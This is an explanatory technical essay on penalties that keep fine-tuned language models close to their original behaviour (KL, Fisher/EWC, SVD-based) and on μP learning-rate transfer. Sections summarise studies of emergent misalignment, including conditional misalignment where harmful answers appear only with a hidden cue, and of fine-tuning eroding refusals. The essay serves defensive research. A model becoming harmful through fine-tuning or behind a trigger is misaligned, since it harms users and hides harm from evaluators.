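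Large language models allow a similar rescaling. A transformer passes information between layers through a running sum called the residual stream. In many designs, every layer normalizes this sum before using it. Multiplying everything the network adds to the stream by ten therefore leaves the outputs essentially unchanged but makes the squared activation distance a hundred times larger. Dividing the distance by the size of the reference model's activations cancels a uniform rescaling, but not one that stretches some hidden units and shrinks others.

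### Output penalties against emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. It is a good test for output penalties because the aim is to leave most behaviour unchanged. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compare several defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each training set had 5,400 examples. A second language model graded answers to 24 open-ended questions on other subjects and to 30 held-out questions from the training domain.

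The KL penalty compared the model with its original version on the training examples. LDIFS, an activation penalty, measured the squared distance between the two models' residual streams at every fifth layer. Persona steering added an "evil" direction to the activations during training, which reduces the pressure to learn the trait in the weights, and removed it afterwards. The researchers also tried mixing in 5% harmless examples, chosen either at random or because deliberately misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than an aligned model did. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

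| Defence | Harmful answers, other subjects | Harmful answers, trained domain | Incoherent answers, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Activation penalty, λ = 1.0 | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Persona steering, strength 5 | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Random harmless examples, 5% | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Selected harmless examples, 5% | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

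Kaczér and colleagues wanted a defence that kept harmful behaviour from spreading but still let the model learn its training data. The KL penalty cut spread by 92% and kept the answers coherent, but it also removed almost half of the trained behaviour. The activation penalty had almost no effect at any of five coefficients from 0.01 to 1.0. This may be more because the coefficients were too small than because the idea is flawed, since even the largest left the trained behaviour untouched.

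The same KL coefficient, λ = 0.1, worked fairly well at two model sizes. On Qwen2.5-32B, harmful answers on other subjects fell from 30.3% to 2.8%, a 91% reduction. This larger model kept a smaller share of the trained behaviour than the smaller model did, 42% compared with 54%. These are single runs on two models from one family, and without a sweep on the larger model, we can't tell whether 0.1 was its best value.

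The coefficient transferred less well between datasets. At λ = 0.03, the penalty cut the 7B model's harmful answers on other subjects by 87% when the model was trained on insecure code, with almost no loss of the trained behaviour, but by only 27% when it was trained on the legal data. Raising λ to 0.3 almost eliminated these answers on the legal data, but it also reduced the trained behaviour from 22.7% to 0.6%.

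A KL penalty also penalizes useful changes as well as harmful ones. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings, such as a plus sign that means multiply. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0% or 1%, the same as with no training. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalty did not hurt accuracy, which was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with β = 0.1, but fell to 61% with β = 1.

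### A penalty on separate prompts

The conflict with useful learning arises partly because the penalty and the task use the same prompts. In *Selective Generalization*, a comparison of seven methods, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues computed the penalty on separate alignment data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, harmless answers to protect its behaviour on other subjects. Simply adding these examples to the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment but worsened performance on the medical task. A KL penalty on the same examples tied with DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers for the best trade-off between alignment and task performance. It did better than more elaborate methods such as Safe LoRA, which projects the weight update onto directions associated with safety training.

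Azarbal and colleagues explain why the same examples worked better in a penalty than as training data. The answers did not come from Qwen, and some were not very well aligned, so training on them taught the model the quirks of the dataset. The penalty only discouraged changes in the model's original probabilities.

If this explanation is right, harmless examples should work much better when the reference model writes the answers. Training on such answers amounts to a forward KL penalty, because the usual training loss differs from the forward KL only by a constant. When Kaczér and colleagues tried this with 5% of such examples, harmful answers on other subjects fell to 2.4% on average, while the trained behaviour stayed at 37.2%, compared with 19.2% under the KL penalty on the training examples. The two methods also differ in strength, but the result fits the idea that the choice of prompts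 determines how much useful learning a penalty blocks.

The prompts must still test behaviour similar to the behaviour they protect. In their other experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors, using data in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model improved at mathematics but also learned to agree with users who were wrong. Examples that correct users about capital cities gave some protection when used in a penalty on KL divergence or internal activations, though results varied widely between runs. Only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic. The study compared curves over a range of penalty strengths and did not reuse one coefficient from Qwen on Gemma.

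*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable evidence. It tested a reverse KL penalty, averaged per token, in nine experiments with models from five families. In most of them the penalty used 1,000 neutral examples. Each experiment used the best of three coefficients (0.1, 0.03 and 0.01), so the penalty did not need the same coefficient for every model. KL still did worst overall among the existing methods that the paper compared with its own.

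Their experiments used pairs of traits that both spread beyond the training data, one wanted and one unwanted. One experiment trained a model on dangerous extreme-sports advice written in French. The goal was for the model to speak French elsewhere without becoming harmful. A KL penalty on English conversations resists both changes. It may well resist French more, because switching languages changes nearly every token, while bad advice can differ from good advice in only a few. Riché and colleagues argue that KL looks strong in tests where any limit on generalization counts as success. That objection applies to both medical-advice experiments above, but less to the sycophancy experiment, where the gains in mathematics were also supposed to spread.

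### Rare but harmful changes

The average KL divergence can be small even when the model's behaviour changes seriously on a few prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a cue, and on those prompts fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful answer from 0.001 to 0.99. The divergence on such a prompt is 6.8 nats, but the average over all prompts is only 0.0007. With β = 0.1, the penalty for this behaviour reduces the average reward by less than 0.0001. If a developer measures the divergence on 1,000 random prompts, there is a 90% chance that none contains the cue.

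Models can behave in much this way, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary conversations mixed with insecure code. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were harmful, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the instructions asked for answers in the form of a Python string, as in a coding task, 22% were harmful with only 20% insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no harmful answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were harmful. The researchers did not test a KL penalty, but they did test mixing in harmless data, so the low rates for that method in the table above may miss harm that appears only with a cue.

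Defenders of output penalties can reply that the problem is the averaging over prompts, not the distance itself. If one penalty prompt in ten contains the cue, the average divergence in the example rises from 0.0007 to 0.68 nats. A developer can also penalize the largest divergence on any prompt, or emphasize the few largest. These versions remain invariant because the proof compares the two models one prompt at a time. A weight penalty needs no prompts, but a small weight distance guarantees little about any particular answer because the distance depends on how the weights are scaled.

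The reply works only if the developer can find prompts that contain the cue. The cues that Dubiński and colleagues found were harmless, such as a mention of fishing, but they resembled the harmful training data, so a penalty on the training prompts would cover many of them. Kaczér and colleagues applied their penalty to the training prompts, which is also where it blocked the most useful learning.

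## The case for measuring weight changes with the Fisher metric

An output penalty requires running both the fine-tuned model and the reference model on some prompts at every training step and comparing their probabilities. A weight penalty needs only the current weights and the old ones. But ordinary weight distance counts changes to every weight equally, which is why rescaling a neuron could change it a hundredfold. The Fisher metric instead counts each change according to how much it affects the model's outputs. A program can measure those effects once, before fine-tuning, and the penalty then needs no more prompts or sampled answers.

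### From weight changes to output changes

Start with a reference model with weights θ₀ and change its weights by a small amount δ. For each prompt x and answer y, let s be the gradient of ln p(y | x; θ) at θ₀, meaning the list of its derivatives with respect to every weight. The Fisher matrix is

F = average of s·sᵀ,

taken over prompts and over answers sampled from the reference model. Each entry on the diagonal is the average squared sensitivity of the log probabilities to one weight. The other entries show how the effects of two weights combine or cancel.

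To connect F with KL divergence, expand the new log probability to second order:

ln p(y | x; θ₀ + δ) ≈ ln p(y | x; θ₀) + sᵀδ + ½·δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The forward KL is the average drop in log probability over the reference model's answers, so it is roughly minus the average of the last two terms.

Probabilities always sum to one, which fixes both averages. The product p·s is the derivative of p, and the derivatives of all the probabilities must sum to zero, so the average of s is zero. Differentiating once more shows that the average of s·sᵀ + H is also zero, so the average of H is −F. This leaves

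KL ≈ ½·δᵀFδ.

The reverse KL gives the same result, because the two divergences differ only at third order and above. A penalty of λ·½·δᵀFδ is therefore in nats, and for small changes λ has the same effect as β in a KL penalty on the same prompts.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to safety. It assumes that the reference model already answers a set of safety prompts ideally. The average drop in log probability of those ideal answers is then exactly the forward KL, which ½·δᵀFδ approximates. The prompts used to compute F must test the behaviour the developer wants to protect, and they may be very different from the fine-tuning data.

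### How the changes in F and δ cancel

Now write the same model in new coordinates. With J again the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old, δ becomes Jδ. By the chain rule, the gradient s becomes J⁻ᵀs, so the Fisher matrix becomes

average of (J⁻ᵀs)·(J⁻ᵀs)ᵀ = J⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹.

Putting both into the squared length gives

(Jδ)ᵀ · J⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹ · (Jδ) = δᵀ · (JᵀJ⁻ᵀ) · F · (J⁻¹J) · δ = δᵀFδ.

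The Fisher matrix therefore follows the conversion rule for metrics given earlier. With ordinary distance, we have to apply that rule ourselves, but recomputing F from the gradients in the new coordinates applies it automatically.

The same cancellation occurs in the rescaled neuron f(x) = v · relu(u · x). If its output is the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the KL divergence is half the squared change in output. At x = 1, the derivative of the output with respect to v is u, so the Fisher entry for v is u².

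| | (1, 1) to (1, 1.2) | (10, 0.1) to (10, 0.12) | (0.1, 10) to (0.1, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared change in v | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 4 |
| Fisher entry for v | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Fisher penalty | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

This invariance is weaker than that of an output distance, which stays the same even if only one of the two models is rescaled. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the Fisher estimate of the distance between them is 32.8 nats, because the step from one to the other is far too long for a second-order approximation to be accurate.

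### A coin in two sets of coordinates

A coin shows how quickly the approximation can fail. Let it land heads with probability p. The derivative of the log probability is 1/p for heads and −1/(1 − p) for tails, so the average square is

F = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1 / (p(1 − p)).

This is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.01. We can also describe the coin by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), in which case F is p(1 − p). The table compares the Fisher estimates in both coordinates with the exact reverse KL.

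| Change in p | Exact KL | Fisher estimate, using p | Fisher estimate, using log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| From 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.169 | 0.505 | 0.031 |
| From 0.01 to 0.011 | 0.000049 | 0.000051 | 0.000046 |

The first two changes are equal in ordinary distance in p, but the second has about eight times the effect in KL divergence. The Fisher estimate is correctly larger for the second change, but overstates its effect by a factor of three.

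In log-odds, the estimate for the second change is about five times too small. The two Fisher estimates for the same pair of coins differ 16-fold. The metric is invariant, but when the change of coordinates is curved, the rule turning δ into Jδ is exact only for very small steps. For the tiny step in the last row, the estimates agree to within about 10%.

Log-odds are the more realistic choice for language models, which compute probabilities from scores called logits. With two possible answers, the difference between the logits is the log-odds. For the answer whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.1, the reverse KL is 0.596, while the Fisher estimate in log-odds is 0.0025, about 240 times smaller. A Fisher penalty can therefore be very weak when a model begins to give answers it almost never gave before, which is the kind of change that reverse KL penalizes most.

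### Chentsov's theorem

Nikolai Chentsov proved that, up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only metric on probability distributions that is invariant under sufficient statistics. These are summaries of data that keep everything useful for telling the distributions apart, so the metric stays the same when we add or remove irrelevant detail. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) cite this theorem in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* to justify using the Fisher metric on neural networks.

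Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no", and fine-tuning changes the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4. Now suppose we count "Yes" and "yes" as separate answers, and each spelling always makes up half of the positive answers. The probabilities then go from 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The spelling doesn't help identify which model produced an answer, so it shouldn't affect the distance between the models. But the sum of squared changes in probability falls from 0.02 to 0.015. The Fisher metric divides each squared change by the old probability before adding, which gives 0.04 both times.

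The theorem covers only infinitesimal changes, so it doesn't determine which distance to use for large ones. For small changes, forward and reverse KL are each approximately half the squared Fisher length, and the squared Hellinger distance is approximately an eighth of it. This is why the KL divergences in the previous section were about four times the squared Hellinger distance for small changes.

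### Elastic weight consolidation

A model with eight billion weights has a Fisher matrix with 64 billion billion entries, far too many to store. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced a practical substitute in 2017, called elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which has become the standard penalty of this kind. EWC keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, one number Fᵢ per weight, and minimizes

task loss + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)².

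EWC gives each weight its own penalty strength, Fᵢ. With Fisher entries of 9 and 1, for example, moving the first weight by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving the second by 0.3. If every Fᵢ were the same, the penalty would be ordinary squared distance.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares such methods and notes that EWC needs a single estimation phase before training. After that, the computation for each step is proportional to the number of weights. A developer could compute the Fᵢ from private safety data and share them, but not the prompts, with people who fine-tune the model.

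The choice of prompts still matters, because it determines F. If a cue appears in one prompt in 10,000, a weight that affects only the answers to those prompts gets a Fisher entry 10,000 times smaller than it would if the cue were always present. EWC therefore penalizes changes in rare behaviour only weakly, as an average KL penalty does. This problem is harder to fix during training with EWC than with a KL penalty, because a developer who discovers a new cue has to estimate F again.

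### Is invariance a reason to choose the Fisher metric?

Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that invariance is no reason to prefer the Fisher metric, because any metric is invariant if people convert it correctly between parameterizations. The Fisher metric also isn't the only one that converts automatically when standard software computes the gradients.

Leaving out the conversion can cause errors. Kristiadi and colleagues calculated a score that statisticians use to choose between models, first for a trained network in its usual coordinates and then with its weights rewritten as lengths and directions. The network's function was the same, but without the conversion the score changed from −212.7 to −227.1.

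Conversion does not help with symmetries, but the Fisher metric does. Suppose two developers download copies of the same model, one with the neuron stored as (1, 1) and the other as (10, 0.1). Under ordinary distance, their penalties for the same change in the function differ a hundredfold, though neither developer has made a mistake. The Fisher metric gives both the same penalty without requiring them to agree on which copy is the original.

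The stronger reason to use the Fisher metric is that it measures how much a weight change affects the model's outputs. Ordinary distance can still penalize a harmless change more than a dangerous one, even when a developer converts it correctly between parameterizations. The objection therefore refutes the claim that only the Fisher metric is invariant, but not the case for measuring changes by their effects.

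### Directions that cost nothing

Large networks usually have many directions in which the weights can change without changing the outputs on the prompts used for F. In these directions δᵀFδ is zero, so F is singular. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that a singular matrix is not a valid metric, since a metric must give every nonzero change a positive length. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant ε to every diagonal entry. They object that damping breaks the link between F and distances between output distributions.

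A singular F is a serious obstacle for methods that need its inverse, such as the natural gradient, an optimizer that uses the inverse to rescale each step. A penalty uses only F itself, and a value of zero seems reasonable for a weight change that has no effect.

A direction that has almost no effect on the output for small steps may have a large effect for longer ones. At (1, 1), increasing u and decreasing v by the same small amount leaves the neuron's output almost unchanged, so the Fisher penalty in that direction is zero. Continuing in that direction to (2, 0) makes the output zero for every input. The Fisher penalty is still zero there, but the true KL divergence at x = 1 is 0.5 nats. Training could therefore move a long way in such a direction without being penalized.

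Damping discourages this drift by adding some ordinary weight distance to the penalty, but this also makes the penalty depend on scaling again. The table shows the same three equivalent changes to the neuron with different amounts of damping.

| | (1, 1) to (1, 1.2) | (10, 0.1) to (10, 0.12) | (0.1, 10) to (0.1, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damping | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Damping of 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.220 |
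| Damping of 1 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 2.020 |

A small ε does little harm where the Fisher entries are large, but it dominates where they are small, as they are in a great many directions in an overparameterized network.

### The approximations people use

A penalty that uses only the diagonal of F, as EWC's does, stays the same when individual weights are rescaled but can change when a reparameterization mixes weights together. Multiplying a weight by c multiplies its squared change by c² and divides its Fisher entry by c², so the two factors cancel.

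Suppose the output follows a bell curve centred on a + b, again with standard deviation 1. Raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 doesn't change the output. The full Fisher matrix gives a penalty of zero, but the diagonal version gives 0.01 because it treats each change separately. If we use the sum and difference of a and b as coordinates instead, the diagonal penalty is also zero. The symmetry between queries and keys in a transformer allows coordinate changes that mix weights in this way.

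Another common shortcut is the empirical Fisher matrix, which uses the answers in a dataset instead of answers sampled from the model. For a coin with p = 0.9, the true Fisher value is 11.1, but the empirical value is 1.2 if every example in the dataset is heads and 100 if every example is tails. The full empirical matrix still converts correctly between coordinates because it consists of products of gradients, but it loses its connection with KL divergence unless the data match the model's own answers.

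Ahmed and colleagues tested an approximate Fisher matrix under a rescaling of layers that left the network's function unchanged. They were measuring sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards around a trained network's weights, and not a fine-tuning penalty. Ordinary sharpness adds up the second derivatives Hᵢᵢ of the loss. Their version divides each one by its damped Fisher entry:

sharpness = Σ Hᵢᵢ / (Fᵢᵢ + ε).

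After the rescaling, ordinary sharpness increased dramatically. The Fisher-based version was much more stable but still changed. Ahmed and colleagues describe this result only in words.

They attribute the remaining change to the diagonal estimate, which they say fails to convert properly when recomputed from the rescaled weights. Damping is a more likely cause. Rescaling a weight by c divides both Hᵢᵢ and Fᵢᵢ by c², so their ratio would be unchanged without the damping term ε. If both are 0.01 and ε is 0.001, the damped ratio Hᵢᵢ/(Fᵢᵢ + ε) is 0.91. Multiplying the weight by ten lowers Hᵢᵢ and Fᵢᵢ to 0.0001, and the damped ratio falls to 0.09.

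Their other measurements also suggest that damping had a large effect. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, Fisher-based sharpness was about 500 times ordinary sharpness in nearly every measurement, although both varied almost 200-fold across batch sizes. Dividing by a nearly constant ε would produce this pattern. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the pattern to a Fisher matrix that is roughly equal in all directions, but such a matrix would normally shrink as the network became more certain of its answers.

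For exact invariance, they recommend richer approximations such as K-FAC, which represents each layer's part of the Fisher matrix as a product of two smaller matrices. That would help with mixing inside a layer, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that K-FAC-based methods are invariant only under a limited class of reparameterizations.

### Fisher penalties for keeping models safe

*AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) uses a Fisher penalty to preserve a model's refusals during fine-tuning. The method builds on LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank matrix that is added to them. It splits each update into a part along the directions with the largest Fisher values and a remainder. A Fisher-weighted penalty restrains the first part, a second penalty stabilizes the remainder, and a third discourages overlap between the two.

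The effect was measured using 5,000 harmless questions and 5,000 harmful requests. Ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning both made Llama 3 refuse fewer harmful requests and produce more toxic text. The new method reduced this deterioration by up to 50% while scoring close to full fine-tuning on standard language tasks. That reduction is for all three penalties together, so it doesn't show how much the Fisher term contributed.

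Das and colleagues compute their Fisher matrix from gradients of the loss on the new task, so large entries mark weights that matter for that task and not necessarily for refusals. For the formula KL ≈ ½·δᵀFδ to describe changes in refusals, the gradients would have to come from the model's own answers to safety prompts. They do offer some evidence that the directions most important to the new task also affect refusals, since even small updates along them noticeably reduced refusals. Penalizing changes in those directions may still block useful learning along with harmful changes.

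The study gives little guidance on whether the coefficients would suit another model. Das and colleagues report that results are sensitive to the two main penalty coefficients, to the number of protected directions, and to the setting that balances two measures of overlap, but they ran all the safety tests on Llama 3. They also fitted a formula for how forgetting grows with the amount of data and shrinks with model size, but they used only 13-billion-parameter models, so the fits can't show how forgetting depends on size.

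### A cheaper stand-in

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* avoids computing the Fisher matrix during training. It uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix amplifies each one. The penalty is

λ · ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²,

where W₀ and W are the old and new weight matrices, and the columns of U and V are the top k output and input directions of W₀. Changes within this block are costly, and all others are free.

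The justification is that the strongest directions overlap with those that have large Fisher values. In the first attention layer of the models tested, the protected block contained only about 5% of the possible direction pairs but held about 20% of the total squared gradient. The remaining 80% or so lay outside the block.

The researchers trained three models on mathematics with λ = 1 and k = 768 throughout. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests and the score on a safety test.

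| Model | Maths, ordinary fine-tuning | Maths, with penalty | Safety, before training | Safety, ordinary fine-tuning | Safety, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.7 | 26.0 | 59.4 | 57.8 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8 | 39.2 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.7 | 26.9 | 65.9 | 60.0 | 60.8 |

All three models did slightly better at mathematics with the penalty than with ordinary fine-tuning, so it didn't stop them from learning the new task. Its effect on safety was small for the Qwen models. The smaller one lost 5.9 points under ordinary fine-tuning, and the penalty prevented less than one point of that loss. The penalty prevented about half of the 7B model's average loss across six non-mathematical tests, including safety, and a quarter of the 3B model's. Training took only 6% more computing time, but peak memory use rose by more than 60%.

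One pair of settings gave some benefit on all three models, which is mildly encouraging for transferring settings between models. The effect of varying k was less consistent. Protecting every direction turns the penalty into ordinary squared weight distance. With λ still at 1, this prevented almost all learning in Llama, whose mathematics score rose only from 17.6 before training to 18.2. The same setting gave Qwen2.5-7B its best average on the non-mathematical tests, while Llama did best on them at k = 768.

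The method also loses the invariance that motivated the Fisher metric. If we multiply all the queries in an attention layer by ten and divide the keys by ten, the singular directions stay the same, but the penalty on the query matrix becomes a hundred times larger for the same change in the function. To be invariant, the penalty must account for how sensitive the directions are in the current units, as well as which ones are sensitive.

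### When curvature leads training back

Some defences identify the directions that matter for safety, then try to remove any part of the training update that points along them. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, even though a random update to a network with billions of weights would probably do little damage. Springer and colleagues prove that such an update would overlap very little with a few fixed directions, and that the expected damage to safety would shrink as the number of weights grew.

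Springer and colleagues offer an explanation based on how the gradient changes during training. In a simple example, a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero, and safety depends only on b. The task reward is a + γ·a·b, where γ measures how strongly the weights interact. At the start, the reward's slope with respect to b is γ·a = 0, so training moves only a. Once a has grown, the slope is no longer zero, and b starts to move too.

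If a grows roughly in step with training time t, then b grows as ½·γt². The KL divergence depends on the square of b, so

KL ≈ ½ · F · b² ≈ F·γ²·t⁴/8,

where F is the Fisher entry for b. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power growth for the early part of training, provided three conditions hold. Safety must depend on a few directions with large Fisher values, the first update must nearly avoid them, and the curvature of the new task's loss must turn later updates towards them.

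This is a good argument against checking only the first update, but it applies less directly to a Fisher penalty, which measures the total displacement from the reference model. In the example, the penalty does nothing while b is zero, but pulls b back as soon as it moves. However, F changes during training, so a penalty that uses the matrix from θ₀ may penalize movement in the wrong directions once the model has moved far enough. Recomputing F repeatedly would lose much of the computational advantage over a KL penalty.

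Springer and colleagues tested part of their theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They estimated F from 100 safe answers, fine-tuned the models on seven datasets, and calculated an approximate δᵀFδ for each weight change. With full fine-tuning, the values were generally higher for the harmful datasets than for the benign ones, but they predicted actual harm less well. Training Qwen on 100 school mathematics problems, which were in the benign group with lower values, raised its harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. Training it on bad medical advice raised its harmfulness only slightly more, to 3.86. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship.

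The experiments did not test the curvature explanation itself. Springer and colleagues say that calculating the curvature term would take too much computation for models of this size, and because they compared models only before and after training, they can't tell whether the damage grew with the fourth power of time.

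## The case for a parameterization in which settings carry over between widths

Penalties based on output distances or the Fisher metric ignore how the weights encode a function. A developer can instead accept that settings depend on the parameterization and choose one in which the best settings approach fixed values as the network gets wider. The best-known example is μP (maximal update parametrization). Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived it to study how infinitely wide networks learn, and it later proved useful for carrying learning rates over from small models to large ones. The reasoning behind μP also shows how a penalty changes with width.

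### Choosing the right units

*Tensor Programs V* (2022), the paper that made μP a practical tuning method, introduces the idea with a sum of random numbers. The sum of n independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 has a standard deviation of √n. If we multiply the sum by c, and the best result has a standard deviation of 2, then the best c is 2/√n, which is 0.2 for 100 numbers and 0.02 for 10,000. Tuning c on 100 numbers and reusing it on 10,000 gives a standard deviation of 20, ten times too large. If we instead write c as α/√n and tune α, the best α is 2 for every n.

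In a network, n is the width and c is a setting such as the learning rate. A network has many settings, and converting only some of them is not enough. Suppose the multiplier is c₁ + c₂, and we write c₁ as α₁/√n but leave c₂ at 0.1. The best α₁ is 1 when n = 100 and −8 when n = 10,000, because α₁ has to make up for the fixed c₂. Similarly, the best learning rate can change with width even if it is scaled correctly, because other settings are not.

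### Why standard scaling fails

Standard scaling chooses starting weights that keep a network's activations at a reasonable size before training. It does not control how much they change once training begins. *Tensor Programs V* shows the problem in a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity:

f(x) = (v·u)·x,

where u holds the n input weights, v holds the n output weights, and v·u is the sum of their products. Standard scaling draws the entries of u with variance 1 and those of v with variance 1/n, so v·u has a variance of 1 at any width.

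One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 changes u to u + θv and v to v + θu. Here θ is a number that depends on the data and the loss but does not grow with n. The output becomes

f(x) = [ v·u + θ(u·u) + θ(v·v) + θ²(u·v) ]·x.

The term u·u is a sum of n squares that average 1, so it is about n, and the output grows in proportion to the width after a single step. The term v·v is only about 1. The change in v produces θ(u·u) and the change in u produces θ(v·v), so the output weights have n times as much effect as the input weights.

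Dividing the learning rate by n stops the growth, but it also divides the effect of the input weights by n, so a wide network hardly trains them. μP instead gives each layer its own learning rate, n for u and 1/n for v, and draws the entries of v with variance 1/n². The output after one step is then

f(x) = [ v·u + (θ/n)(u·u) + θn(v·v) + θ²(u·v) ]·x.

Now v·v is about 1/n, so both middle terms are about θ, and the other two shrink as the network widens. The table shows the two middle terms for θ = 0.1.

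| Scaling | Effect of changing v, n = 100 | Effect of changing v, n = 10,000 | Effect of changing u, n = 100 | Effect of changing u, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning rate 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standard, learning rate 1/n | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| μP | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The name "maximal update" means that every layer changes as much as it can without making the activations or outputs grow with width.

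### The rule for Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. So each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, regardless of the gradient's size.

The μP rule for Adam follows from how sums grow. A sum of n terms of similar size grows as √n if their signs are random, because they partly cancel, and as n if they tend to have the same sign. Starting weights are random, so a hidden unit that sums n inputs needs starting weights of about 1/√n (a variance of 1/n) to keep the sum from growing with width. Training changes the weights in ways that are correlated with the inputs, so the effects of these changes tend to add up, and each change must be about 1/n. Input weights don't need to be scaled with width because the number of inputs each unit sums is fixed.

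| Weights | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, μP | Adam learning rate, standard | Adam learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | constant | constant | constant | constant |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | constant | 1/n |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n² | constant | 1/n |

In a transformer, the input weights include the embedding, which turns each token into a list of n numbers. The output weights produce the logits, and the large matrices in between are hidden weights. μP also changes how attention scores are scaled. A query and a key of dimension d are unrelated at the start of training, so their dot product grows as √d, and transformers normally divide it by √d. During training the two become correlated, so their dot product grows as d, and μP divides by d instead.

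The entries in the table show how each setting scales with width. A developer chooses a base width, such as 256, at which μP and standard scaling agree. To move to a width of 4,096, the developer divides the hidden and output learning rates by 16. The standard deviation of the initial output weights is also divided by 16, compared with 4 under standard scaling.

### The 2022 tests

*Tensor Programs V* first showed that settings transfer badly under standard scaling. In small image classifiers, the best learning rate changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest one, and sometimes training failed altogether. Under μP, the best rate at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192.

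The researchers then tuned small language models and copied the settings to large ones. For BERT-large, a text-reading model with 350 million parameters, they tuned a 13-million-parameter model. The tuning took about as much compute in total as training BERT-large once. With the copied settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned baseline. Copying settings without μP made training diverge.

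Their largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They reduced the width to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, and trained this small model 467 times with random settings. Of these runs, 350 used 4 billion tokens and 117 used 16 billion, while the full model trained on 300 billion. Since computing cost is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, the tuning cost was

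0.04 · (350 · 4 + 117 · 16) / (6.7 · 300) ≈ 0.065,

or about 7% of the cost of pretraining the large model. The resulting model beat the original 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests and was comparable to the 13-billion-parameter version.

That comparison does not isolate the effect of μP. The researchers mistakenly gave the new model a different form of attention from the baseline, and they had to train it at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging. Direct sweeps over many widths give stronger evidence that the best learning rate under μP stays the same as width changes. *DistP* (2026) also finds this stability with a μP-based rule when several copies of a model train separately and periodically average their weights, while the best rate under standard scaling shifts with width.

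The theory covers less than the experiments. Hayou proves that the learning rate transfers in deep linear networks when only the hidden weights are trained. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that the usual derivation of μP assumes a fixed number of training steps as width grows. In practice, developers often increase the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so the number of steps grows with the square of the width. The derivation also assumes that weight changes line up fully with the activations they multiply, but measurements do not confirm this. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which transfer works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay.

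### Measuring the quality of transfer

A parameterization isn't necessarily good just because its best learning rate is the same at every width. If the best rate under standard scaling were 3/n at width n, a developer could define a new setting, the rate times n, whose best value would always be 3. Kalra and Barkeshli therefore ask how predictable the loss is at new widths, how the effect of a learning rate error on the loss changes as models grow, and whether the parameterization leads to a worse loss in very wide models.

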